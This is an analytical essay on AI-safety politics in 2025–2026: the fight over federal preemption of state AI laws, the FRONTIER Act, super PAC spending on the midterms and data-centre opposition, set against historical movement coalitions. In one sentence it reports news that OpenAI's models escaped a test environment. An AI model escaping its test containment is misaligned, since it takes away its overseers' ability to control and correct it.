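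One advertisement showed 1960s civil rights marches and accused Trahan of siding with "AI oligarchs". The other played "Amazing Grace" over headlines that linked chatbots to a suicide and a school shooting. In *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle*, the columnist Jon Keller called the advertisements character assassination and wondered what they could achieve, since Trahan faced only token opposition for re-election. Trahan told him that the draft made the toughest state laws national.

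Carson was more careful in the Boston Globe, where he acknowledged that the draft "does not ban every state AI law" and that it preserved many rules that apply after a model's release. Most of the harms in the advertisements came from chatbots already on sale, which states could have kept regulating. The advertisements were misleading about the draft as a whole, even if it might have blocked some state laws against those harms.

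ARI also had reasons that didn't depend on children's deaths or civil rights marches. Carson argued in ARI's statement when the draft appeared, *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (MacKenzie), that it would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. Technology was changing fast, and for two decades states had acted while Congress stalled. If the federal rules proved too weak, no state could have strengthened them until the freeze ended.

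ARI then helped organise a letter from 203 state legislators in 42 states, led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican. The legislators warned that the industry would use the clause in court to challenge state laws it was not meant to cover. More than 130 civil society groups, including the service workers' union SEIU, signed a separate letter organised by Demand Progress.

### Why the alliance could block but not trade

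Anton Leicht, who also criticised the movement's earlier alignments, thinks the 2025 alliance explains much of this. In *The Flood*, he argues that safety groups bet that later offers would be better because public concern about AI was growing, and that they tied themselves to an alliance so broad that it could agree only on what to oppose. Most of its members, he writes, "would never go for a deal that traded away preemption for narrow AI safety".

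A mixed alliance can block a bill more easily than it can negotiate one, because its members can oppose the bill for different reasons. In 2025 a union and a conservative governor could both oppose the ban without discussing what should replace it. To accept the June draft, the members would have had to agree that its benefits outweighed what they would give up, and most of the benefits went to safety groups, which would have gained the audits. Unions were offered 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. Child-safety groups would have kept most of their laws but gained little, and state officials would have lost power.

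Other members of the alliance might have accepted preemption in return for different protections. In March 2026 Blackburn published her own Senate draft, which would have overridden conflicting state laws. Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* notes that the draft included a bill on children's online safety and another against unauthorised copies of a person's voice or likeness. Blackburn had helped to defeat the ten-year ban, but she was willing to accept some preemption in return for the protections she cared about, which were not the ones safety groups wanted most. A bill that satisfied every member of the alliance would have had to regulate far more of the industry and would have been much harder to pass.

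A safety group that accepted the June draft would also have angered the allies it might need against the next ban. This is a drawback of the alliance even if nobody ever threatened to leave. Leicht also fears that the alliance will lead politicians with new ideas about AI safety to expect "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it" and keep quiet. As a remedy, he proposes having more separate safety groups.

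Leicht admits that he liked the draft, calls neither of the movement's choices unreasonable, and doubts that the bill would have passed anyway. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry groups opposed the bill too.

### How the bill changed

On July 23 Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the draft's safety rules. Its preemption clause covered new state obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly protected state laws on minors. The bill also let the commerce secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers who disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office, which also describes the secretary's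 power.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) changed its tone in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, saying it was pleased that the sponsors had addressed some of its concerns. Its remaining objections were mostly specific. The bill would preempt state laws immediately, although its new system of outside auditors would take years to set up. The limit on the states was narrower than before, but it had become permanent because the preemption clause no longer had an end date. Developers would still decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model, and whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

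Several groups were more enthusiastic in *What They're Saying*, a set of comments collected by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had joined the May petition, called it "meaningfully better" than the draft. Trahan's office chose favourable comments, but the selection is still informative because the groups quoted worked mainly on AI policy and none was a union. Once the terms improved, some safety groups could discuss a trade, but the wider alliance had given no sign that it would follow them.

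The bill moved closer to the alliance's position after the Democrats won Congress in November. On November 19 Trahan proposed a "floor", under which the federal law would override only weaker state laws. This would address Carson's complaint about a federal ceiling, since states could keep stricter safety laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

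### Steering or sound bargaining

ARI's opposition to the June draft doesn't look much like steering by its allies, because a safety group with no union ties could still have objected to a three-year freeze and to auditors who didn't yet exist. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing and praised the FRONTIER Act, also wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI's response in July suggests bargaining, since a group that opposed preemption only to please its allies would have had less reason to welcome a bill that still included it.

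The advertisements look more like steering. They used a safety group's money and reputation to campaign on civil rights and chatbot deaths, and did not address whether the draft would make the most powerful models safer. ARI may have chosen those subjects as a tactic, because voters care more about them than about audits, or it may have adopted its allies' priorities. Even if it was a tactic, the movement lost some credibility with people who read the draft.

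Whether the bargaining was sound depends on how much the June draft was worth. Suppose a safety group values the draft at 10 points more than the existing state laws, and a later, better bill at 20 points more. If passing the draft would rule out the later bill, blocking the draft is worthwhile only if the later bill has a better than even chance of becoming law. If Congress would be just as likely to pass the later bill with the draft already in force, blocking the draft gains nothing. This holds even though the draft was unlikely to pass, because refusing to support it matters only if support would have got it passed. But if the group thinks the draft is no better than the state laws, it loses nothing by blocking it. Leicht thinks the safety gains "would unmistakably be real", while ARI thought they didn't justify what would be given up for them.

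Playing for time seems to be working so far, because each version of the bill has been better for the movement in most respects. The alliance deserves only part of the credit. The sponsors had presented the June text as a draft for comment from the start, according to a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). In the week they introduced the revised bill, news broke that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment, and one Republican co-sponsor cited the escape as a reason to act. The November election, which made a federal floor possible, was decided mostly by the cost of living.

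### Federal legislation in December 2026

Congress has still passed neither a ban on state AI laws nor a frontier safety law. Obernolte and Trahan split the June draft into 11 bills, and by mid-September none had reached the House floor. At that point, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a combined vote in December. He has not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she may go ahead without him. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

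Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require there. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need at least 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him, assuming every member voted and no Democrat defected. The White House's letter to Utah suggests he might veto it, although it may have objected to states writing such rules rather than to the rules themselves. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, expects federal action to stall and the states to pass more laws. Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in Utah's next session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

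## AI safety money and party politics in the 2026 midterm elections

While Congress debated state AI laws, donors on both sides tried to influence who would win seats in the 2026 midterm elections. The main safety group was Public First, a network that supported Democrats and Republicans who wanted stricter rules for AI companies. Ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Most of its Democrats won, but most of its Republicans lost in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere.

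### Public First and its rivals

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead Public First. Carson also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that advertised against Lori Trahan. CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* reports that the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, began in late 2025 as a counterweight to the group Leading the Future.

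Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national AI law that overrides state ones. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. By April 2026 the group and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). They copied a method the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024, which *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes as building a huge fund, attacking candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and giving money to potential allies in both parties.

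Public First has a similar structure. Its nonprofit can run ads about AI as a political issue, while three super PACs pay for election campaigns. One is bipartisan, Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans. A Republican candidate can therefore benefit from a committee that never spends money on Democrats. The network's aims include informing the public about AI companies, limiting exports of AI chips, and opposing preemption of state laws without a strong federal standard, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

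Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says this money "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million directly to the super PACs, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave them more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

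In the spring the nonprofit also sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. The nonprofit had other donors, so this doesn't show that it broke Anthropic's condition. But when a company pays for a group's policy work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates, and few voters would distinguish that from the company funding the candidates itself.

Trackers of campaign money often count two other organisations, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, as "pro-safety", although their goals differ from those of the safety movement. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) calls them AI populists. Guardrails Alliance draws on tech workers and teachers' unions, and one of the leaders of Tomorrow Together worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. The populists think the problem is who controls AI, rather than the technology itself. They want to make AI-industry money so politically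 damaging that politicians refuse it, and to make the Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. If they succeeded completely, they would also hurt Public First, because many of its donors work at AI companies and it needs Republican allies.

### The race in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In November 2025 he was one of many Democrats running for a House seat in Manhattan when Leading the Future chose him as its first target. He was far from the lead at the time, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had boosted his campaign. By March the two networks had spent $2.55 million on the race. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that each network had a poll that seemed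 to show its own advertisements were working, and that the polls contradicted each other.

Bores finished second in the June primary to Micah Lasher, who took 39 per cent of the vote. Published spending totals for the race differ because they count different spenders. The two most common figures for the money behind Bores come from an NDTV Profit report published after the November election and from Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

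| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million for Bores | Public First's spending alone | NDTV Profit |
| $19 million for Bores | All pro-safety super PACs, including Public First's | Rogelberg |
| $8.1 million against Bores | Leading the Future's spending | Stan |
| $21.3 million for and against | Both networks' spending in federal records, without other groups | Sledge |

The other $4 million for Bores came from smaller committees. Public First's allies included Dream NYC, whose donors worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Public First's $15 million and Leading the Future's $8.1 million add up to about $23 million, nearly $2 million more than Sledge found in the records. These figures may include costs that the groups didn't have to report as spending on a candidate.

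On any of these counts, Bores had about twice as much outside AI money behind him as against him, but he lost. His loss is only weak evidence that the money had no effect, because Lasher was the favourite and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him. Bores might have finished much lower without the attention.

A more serious criticism is that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. The Anti-Saloon League stayed out of a race when both candidates supported prohibition. By that rule, Public First should not have spent its $15 million.

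Public First had a reason to break such a rule, because other politicians were watching. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group called Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending a signal. Leading the Future wanted legislators to know that writing an AI law without the industry's input would make them a target, while Public First wanted them to know they would have help. If Bores had faced $8 million of attacks alone, legislators in other states might well have dropped their bills. But he lost even with the help, so a cautious legislator could still have decided to drop a bill.

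The race also damaged the safety donors' reputation. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of "the two big AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's donations could not legally have paid for the campaign, and Brockman had given his own money rather than OpenAI's. But Lasher treated all of it as corporate money, and the crowd of Manhattan Democrats was evidently receptive.

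In the following months, the race hurt the winning side more than the losing side. Public First Action said on June 30 that it had raised $20 million in the previous ten days and more than $80 million in total, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future a second $25 million after many of OpenAI's employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again.

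### The November results

Public First entered fewer races than it had planned. When every candidate it had supported except Bores had won, Carson told CNBC that it would spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms. It eventually backed 17 candidates for Congress, though Carson's figure may have included state races. Both networks avoided most close contests between Democrats and Republicans. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

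The Democrats who won with Public First's help included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, each the architect of a major state AI law. Four of the Republicans it supported lost: Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. Gage calls Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the exception among the Republicans. Singer lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary. A voter in that district who cared only about AI regulation might have had to vote Republican, but Moskowitz, the industry's candidate, won because it was a strong year for Democrats.

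Leading the Future had a better win record, but many of its winners had safe seats. NDTV Profit counted 41 winners among the 48 candidates it backed, with two of the other races not yet called. The group entered three competitive general-election races, backed a Republican in each, and lost all three. Its network spent the most, $4.8 million, on Senator Darline Graham, whose opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won Graham's state, South Carolina, by 18 points.

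The populists claimed a perfect record. All six candidates whom Tomorrow Together opposed lost, and so did all five whom Guardrails Alliance opposed in the general election. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so ten people lost in all, nine of them Republicans.

The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. A Democratic wave can't explain his defeat, so this race is the best evidence that the group's attacks worked. But it is only one race, and a sitting congressman can lose for many reasons.

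### Why the effect of the money is hard to measure

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Almost every demographic group moved towards them compared with 2024, and voters aged 18 to 29 moved by 32 points, according to The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*. In such a year, a candidate's party predicts the result so well that most other influences are hard to detect.

Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won, but this win rate is weak evidence of its influence. Suppose, hypothetically, that a network backs ten Democrats and seven Republicans in districts where nine in ten of the Democrats and one in seven of the Republicans would have won without its help. Even if its money changed nothing, it should expect nine Democrats and one Republican to win, which is also 10 out of 17. The losses are similarly weak evidence that candidates' views on AI hurt them,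 since Public First's Republicans probably lost because they were Republicans.

A fairer test would compare candidates of the same party in similar districts, some with a network's support and some without. The comparison would still mislead if the network chose people who were already likely to win, as Leading the Future mostly did. It would also require reliable spending figures. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, but the federal records that Gage used on November 6 show only $44.4 million from all the safety and populist super PACs combined. Policy advertisements may account for some of the difference, and the committees still had to report their spending for the last weeks of the campaign.

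A partisan wave can't decide a primary, because all the candidates belong to one party. In North Carolina, a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help Democratic congresswoman Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, against a progressive challenger, Nida Allam. NDTV Profit reports that Foushee won narrowly, in which case the money could have decided the race. But Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she "sailed" to victory. Either way, the money helped defend an incumbent against a challenger from the party's left, where the populists find much of their support.

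### What voters said about AI

In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. But nearly nine in ten voters said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor, according to Cyprus Mail's *US midterms* (2026). Asked in exit polls for their single top concern, almost 40 per cent of voters chose the economy and nearly a third chose the state of democracy.

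AI ranks low in polls that ask people which issues matter most to them. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cites an October survey by The New York Times and Siena in which less than 1 per cent of the electorate called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Gallup's respondents put AI tenth out of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. In June, Blue Rose Research had ranked it 29th of 39, although its importance had grown faster than that of any other issue. Many people will agree that an issue matters to them but very few will put it first, and KFF found a similar gap for pesticides among MAHA voters.

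Voters who put AI first could decide only races with margins below about 2 points, by the same arithmetic that applied to the Anti-Saloon League. Few congressional races are that close, and some voters who put AI first may want less regulation.

Concerns about AI and the cost of living overlap, though. Electricity prices rose by 6.9 per cent in 2025, and data centres accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the growth in power demand, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. Voters who tell a pollster that the cost of living decided their vote might be partly objecting to a nearby data centre that they blame for their electricity bill.

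### Data-centre opponents as possible allies

Voters sided with data-centre opponents in 40 of 41 local measures. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Ohio accounted for 21 of the successful measures, so the opposition was less evenly spread than the total suggests. The successful measures also varied in strength, from outright bans and temporary halts to approval requirements and zoning rules.

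Opponents of local data centres are obvious allies for an AI safety movement with few voters of its own. They vote in town elections and come from both parties. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent opposed data centres in their own communities, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans. Companies also need data centres to train and run large models, so communities that refuse to host them could in principle slow AI development.

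The researchers also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Some 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent the effect on their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of electricity and water. Another 13 per cent expressed general distrust of AI and the industry, the answer closest to the safety movement's concerns. A company could resolve many of the other objections by paying for its own power, recycling its water and building further from houses, but these changes would not make AI models any less dangerous.

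Local bans may also just move data centres elsewhere. Cato points out that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia. A national ban, which Senator Bernie Sanders has called for, would be harder to avoid inside the United States, but it would not bind companies abroad.

An alliance with data-centre opponents therefore makes most sense for a safety group that wants fewer data centres for its own reasons. A group that wants audits and incident reports would have to ask angry residents to care about something else once they had stopped construction. Until then, its staff would spend their time on water and zoning. Some residents might listen, since people who have fought one AI company may be more willing to believe bad things about the others.

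### Whether safety is now a Democratic cause

An issue becomes sorted by party when Democratic and Republican voters, who once held mixed views on it, move to opposite sides, often because they follow politicians who took positions first. In November 2025, Weigel could still describe worry about AI as "without an anchor in one party". In a poll that GZERO Media cited in March 2026, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI.

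By August the parties were 24 points apart on local data centres. This gap doesn't prove that voters had divided along party lines in the meantime, because a person can be nervous about AI and still want the construction jobs. But during the campaign many Democrats made opposition to data centres a main theme, while Trump said that Americans who wanted to live in "squalor" should go without one. Cato reports that in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, voters who called AI and data centres an important factor were more likely to vote for the Democratic Senate candidate. The August survey found a similar link with voting intentions, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. The survey can't show which came first. Some people may have chosen a Democrat because of data centres, and others may have adopted the opinion of a candidate they already liked.

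On one view, the election tied AI safety to the Democrats and to anger at data centres. Most of the Republicans whom Public First supported will not be in Congress, so it will have few examples there of conservatives who support AI safety and succeed politically. The loudest new voices on AI are progressives such as Greg Casar of Texas, who wants the House majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". Describing AI regulation this way gives Republican senators a strong reason to oppose it. If Republicans stop competing for the movement's support, Democrats can take its donors for granted, as Frymer's theory would predict.

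Others think the elections strengthened the movement. It now has members of Congress who have written AI laws and understand the details, although Colorado has since weakened the one Rutinel wrote. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, who advised President Biden, argues that members of Congress will fear voters much more than the industry's spending. Some candidates the industry backed seem to agree. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, and he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails.

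Carson expects AI safety to be a test for candidates of both parties in 2028, and says Graham's defeat shows that "being pro-data center can't help you". Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist for technology clients, told Miller and colleagues that her party's talk of beating China had not resonated where it needed to. But *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026), an opinion article in The Blaze, reports Kovacevich's finding that Democratic candidates for governor who did not support data-centre bans did better than those who did. The two groups probably ran in different kinds of state, so this comparison isn't decisive either, though Republicans could use it as an excuse to ignore Carson.

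The results don't show that a two-party strategy was a mistake. Republicans lost regardless of their views on AI, so Public First would have had a better record in November if it had backed only Democrats. But it would have been no closer to a federal law, because Democrats alone can't reach 60 votes in the Senate or override Trump's veto. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that anyone serious about regulation should "focus on a broad coalition". He has an interest in making regulation sound difficult, but he is right that the movement needs votes from both parties to pass a bill. The industry needs fewer votes because it only has to block one.

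The Republicans who remain therefore matter to the movement out of proportion to their number. Ricketts will have a vote in the Senate, while a new Democratic congressman from a safe seat may add little to a majority that already wants AI rules. A network that judged its candidates by how many won would be tempted to favor the Democrat. It would also have to keep its donors interested after a victory, and the anti-war movement failed to keep its marchers interested after theirs.

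### Plans for 2028

None of the groups has said it will stop. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left and calls its work a "multi-cycle effort". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Carson said Public First had shown its "might". Guardrails Alliance repeated that it wants to make AI money politically toxic, and it did not exempt money from people who want safer AI.

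Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts has promised to send technology executives a large number of subpoenas. Within days of the vote, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas.

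## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Some movements won a great deal despite losing control of their goals, while others kept control but didn't get what they wanted. The anti-abortion movement could hardly leave the Republican Party, yet the Supreme Court overturned Roe. The groups that fought the federal ban on state AI laws stayed independent but still have no federal safety law. The table below therefore lists each result separately from the conditions that might explain it. The entries are judgements, and some conditions changed during an alliance.

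| Case | Exit threat | Could outsiders check the demand? | Did a stronger interest in the coalition oppose it? | Who held the money and leaders | Overlap with the ally's supporters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Saloon League | Strong, but weak by 1928 | Yes, by roll call | No | The League, with church money | Low at first, largely Republican by 1928 | Won Prohibition, later lost it |
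| Nuclear freeze | Weak by 1984 | Hardly for the resolution, easily for the MX missile | Partly: Democrats who favoured military spending | The movement, with some large donors | High by 1984 | Diluted resolution, probable influence on Reagan |
| Anti-abortion movement | Weak in general elections, stronger in primaries | Slowly for judges, easily for the pill rule | No, but swing voters did after 2022 | The movement | Very high | Roe overturned, then a party retreat |
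| Anti-war movement | Weak once marchers left | Yes, by funding votes and troop numbers | Not clearly | The movement, partly with Democratic donors | About half of marchers in early 2007 | Movement collapsed, wars continued |
| Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) | Some, weakened by Kennedy's cabinet post | Yes for pesticides | Yes on pesticides, no on vaccines | Its leader joined the government | About two-thirds Republican | Gains on vaccines, losses on pesticides |
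| AI safety and security officials | Very weak | Not once the tests were secret | Yes on chips (Nvidia), no on testing | The movement had money, the government ran the institute | Low, though some staff took government jobs | Testing continued, results unpublished |
| Alliance against limits on state AI laws | Real | Yes, in the text of a bill | Not on the ban, but most allies had little to gain from a trade | Each group kept its own | Low | Ban defeated, no federal safety law |
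| AI safety election money | Real, since donors can fund either party | Only when Congress votes | Yes: industry donors to both parties | The movement, partly with AI company employees' money | Low | 10 of 17 candidates won, no federal safety law |

### Which conditions go with a loss of control

Movements that could credibly threaten to leave their coalition mostly set their own terms. The Anti-Saloon League did so for decades, and the movements in the two recent AI alliances have done so thus far. Where the threat was weak, the ally usually decided how much the movement got.

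Research on coalition governments points to the same conclusion. *Who gets what and when in coalition governments*, from the Hertie School, describes a measure of each party's bargaining power that Mark Kayser and Jochen Rehmert built and used to predict changes in policy. In 2011 Germany's Free Democrats governed with Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, the opposition Greens rose in the polls, which gave Merkel another possible partner and weakened the Free Democrats, who had no other party to govern with. They could not stop her courting the Greens, and the government decided to give up nuclear power.

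The anti-abortion movement doesn't fit the pattern, since it was no freer to leave its party when it won than when it later lost ground. The difference was how many swing voters the party risked losing over the movement's demands. MAHA allows a similar comparison within one alliance, because it did well on vaccines and badly on pesticides, which farmers and chemical companies wanted to keep. This comparison is imperfect because different agencies handled the two issues. Still, how much a demand would harm the ally seems to explain these results better than the movement's freedom to leave.

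A movement can more easily notice a broken promise when outsiders can check whether its demand has been met, but being able to check doesn't make anyone keep the promise. Anti-war activists could count the troops in Afghanistan, and MAHA's activists could read the glyphosate order. The League and New Zealand's peace movement gained more from checking because politicians expected them to punish broken promises.

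Sharing members with a party weakened the threat to withdraw support in both the anti-war and anti-abortion movements, but only the anti-war movement lost much of its membership. Democrats left the anti-war marches once their party was in power, while abortion opponents kept canvassing for Republicans who had disappointed them. The anti-abortion movement may have kept its members partly because it had lasting organisations with paid campaigns, which gave people something to do after a victory.

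The freeze campaign, the anti-war groups and the anti-abortion groups all had their own leaders and money, but that did not protect them when their allies stopped delivering. Losing a leader to the government harmed MAHA more obviously, but one case can't show how common that is.

These patterns are suggestive at best. If each of the five conditions were either present or absent, they could combine in 32 ways, and eight cases cover at most a quarter of them.

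### How the choice of cases distorts the comparison

People who warn against alliances remember the ones that went wrong. Suppose that 100 movements join coalitions and 20 lose control of their goals. Writers later retell 10 of those 20 cases as warnings, but describe only 4 of the other 80. A reader would then know of 14 alliances, 10 of which went wrong, and might put the risk at 71 per cent when it was 20 per cent.

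Academic research has nearly the opposite bias. Kolb complains in *Protest and Opportunities* that scholars prefer strong, successful movements and rarely study failed ones in depth. For example, comparisons of campaigns against nuclear power include France, Germany and the United States far more often than Belgium, Canada or Japan, where the campaigns were weak. This makes it almost impossible to test whether a movement's strength affects the outcome.

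The two biases don't cancel out, because stories of betrayal exaggerate the danger of joining a coalition, while studies of famous movements exaggerate how much movements achieve by any method. Neither group includes many movements that refused all allies and disappeared. The Prohibition Party and Occupy Wall Street suggest that isolation also hurts movements, but two examples aren't enough to show how much it usually does.

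The eight cases also influence one another. Brad Carson leads organisations in two of the AI cases, and activists learn from earlier campaigns, so one mistake or one lucky year can affect several cases and look like a pattern. The three AI cases are unfinished, and their outcomes could still change. Someone judging the Anti-Saloon League in 1920 would have missed the repeal of Prohibition.

### Gamson's 53 groups

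The sociologist William Gamson tried to avoid the problem of famous cases in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) by assembling a representative sample of 53 American groups that had challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945. Giugni's *The outcomes of social movements* (1994) reports that Gamson asked whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman for its cause, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages. Together, the two answers give four possible outcomes.

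| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents accepted the group** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **Opponents did not accept the group** | Preemption | Collapse |

Gamson uses "preemption" to mean that people got some of what a group wanted while the group itself got no recognition, not that federal law displaced state law. The Populists came close to this, since the income tax entered the Constitution four years after their party dissolved. Gamson's "co-optation" is narrower than Selznick's because it requires that the group's supporters gain nothing. The freeze resolution fits Gamson's definition fairly well, if one leaves out the movement's later influence on Reagan. MAHA would need a different label for each of its demands.

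*The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) reports that most of the 53 groups had some form of success, though failure was common. Groups with a single issue did better than groups with several, which supports the Anti-Saloon League's approach. Successful groups also tended to be centralised and bureaucratic, and to avoid splitting into factions.

According to Giugni, Steedly and Foley reanalysed Gamson's published data with more advanced statistics and ranked the conditions linked to success. The most important was not aiming to displace opponents. The number of alliances came next, ahead of unity and limited goals. This is some of the best evidence in favour of joining a coalition, because it comes from a broad sample rather than a few celebrated partnerships. But allies may prefer groups that already look likely to win, which would explain part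 of the link between alliances and success.

In a more damaging reanalysis, the sociologist Jack Goldstone found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on its success, and that the timing of success depended on national crises. Gamson and others disputed his methods. In a third reanalysis, Frey and colleagues found that unity and modest aims did matter, but they called for a model that also included outside conditions. The Anti-Saloon League's history fits both sides of this dispute, since its victory probably required a world war as well as its bloc in Congress.

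Gamson's categories measure a group's relations with its opponents rather than with its allies, where entanglement occurs. They also don't show whether a successful group gave up other goals to win. His sample included many trade unions, which could strike against an employer, and it ended before television, modern campaign finance and most federal regulation.

Amenta and colleagues reviewed studies of 54 movements and movement organisations, published in leading sociology journals between 2001 and 2009. They judged the movement's influence strong in 18 cases, moderate in 20, weak in 12 and absent in 3, and judged that in 1 case the movement had hurt its own cause. Three-quarters of the findings each concerned only one policy, so a movement could count as influential even if it had failed to achieve most of its goals.

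The largest movements were much more likely to have influence. Only 3 of 24 analyses of the labour, Black civil rights and feminist movements found weak influence or none, while 13 of 30 analyses of all the others found weak, no or negative influence. Movements also rarely succeeded on their own. Of the 50 analyses that found a positive effect, 47 found that it depended on something else, such as which party held power. A small movement therefore needs allies more than the famous cases suggest, but it has less to offer those allies.

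The same review lists issues that movements find especially hard to influence, including military matters and those with a lot of money or power at stake. The freeze and anti-war movements faced this difficulty whatever alliances they made. AI safety increasingly faces it too, now that the National Security Agency helps decide which models count as dangerous and the companies that build them are among the richest in the world.

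### Do junior partners in government lose votes?

The political scientists Heike Klüver and Jae-Jae Spoon studied European parties that joined governments as junior partners to a larger party, using data from 219 elections in 28 countries between 1972 and 2017. They report in Good Authority's *Across Europe coalition governments are hurting political parties that join them* that junior partners lost an average of 17 per cent of the vote at the next election, compared with senior partners. This is presumably a share of each party's own vote, since many junior partners never have 17 percentage points to lose.

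Klüver and Spoon give two explanations for why a junior coalition partner can lose votes. A junior partner has to compromise, so it often can't deliver what it promised. Germany's Free Democrats campaigned in 2009 for a major tax reform and joined the government, but never got the reform. In 2013 they won too few votes to stay in parliament. Voters also find it hard to tell a junior partner from the party that leads the government, so they have less reason to vote for the junior partner.

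However, a small party deciding whether to join a government can rarely lead one instead. Its alternative is to stay in opposition, and opposition parties did only 3 per cent better than junior partners. If the two figures use the same scale, joining hurts a party much less than the first figure suggests. Joining may not explain all of the smaller gap either, because parties tend to enter government after a good election and might have lost some votes anyway.

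Germany's Social Democrats show how hard it is to find the cause of a party's decline from a single case. Dostal's *German Social Democracy* recounts how their vote fell from 40.9 per cent in 1998 to 16.4 per cent in 2025. They governed for most of those years, but sometimes as the senior partner, so being the junior partner can't explain the whole decline.

Some junior partners try to keep a separate identity by disagreeing with their allies elsewhere. *Overcoming the cost of governance* (Nonnemacher and Spoon, 2025) examined votes in the European Parliament from 1999 to 2009. When conflict inside a national coalition increased, members from the junior party were more likely to vote against the prime minister's party. We can't tell from these votes whether the junior party's supporters at home notice.

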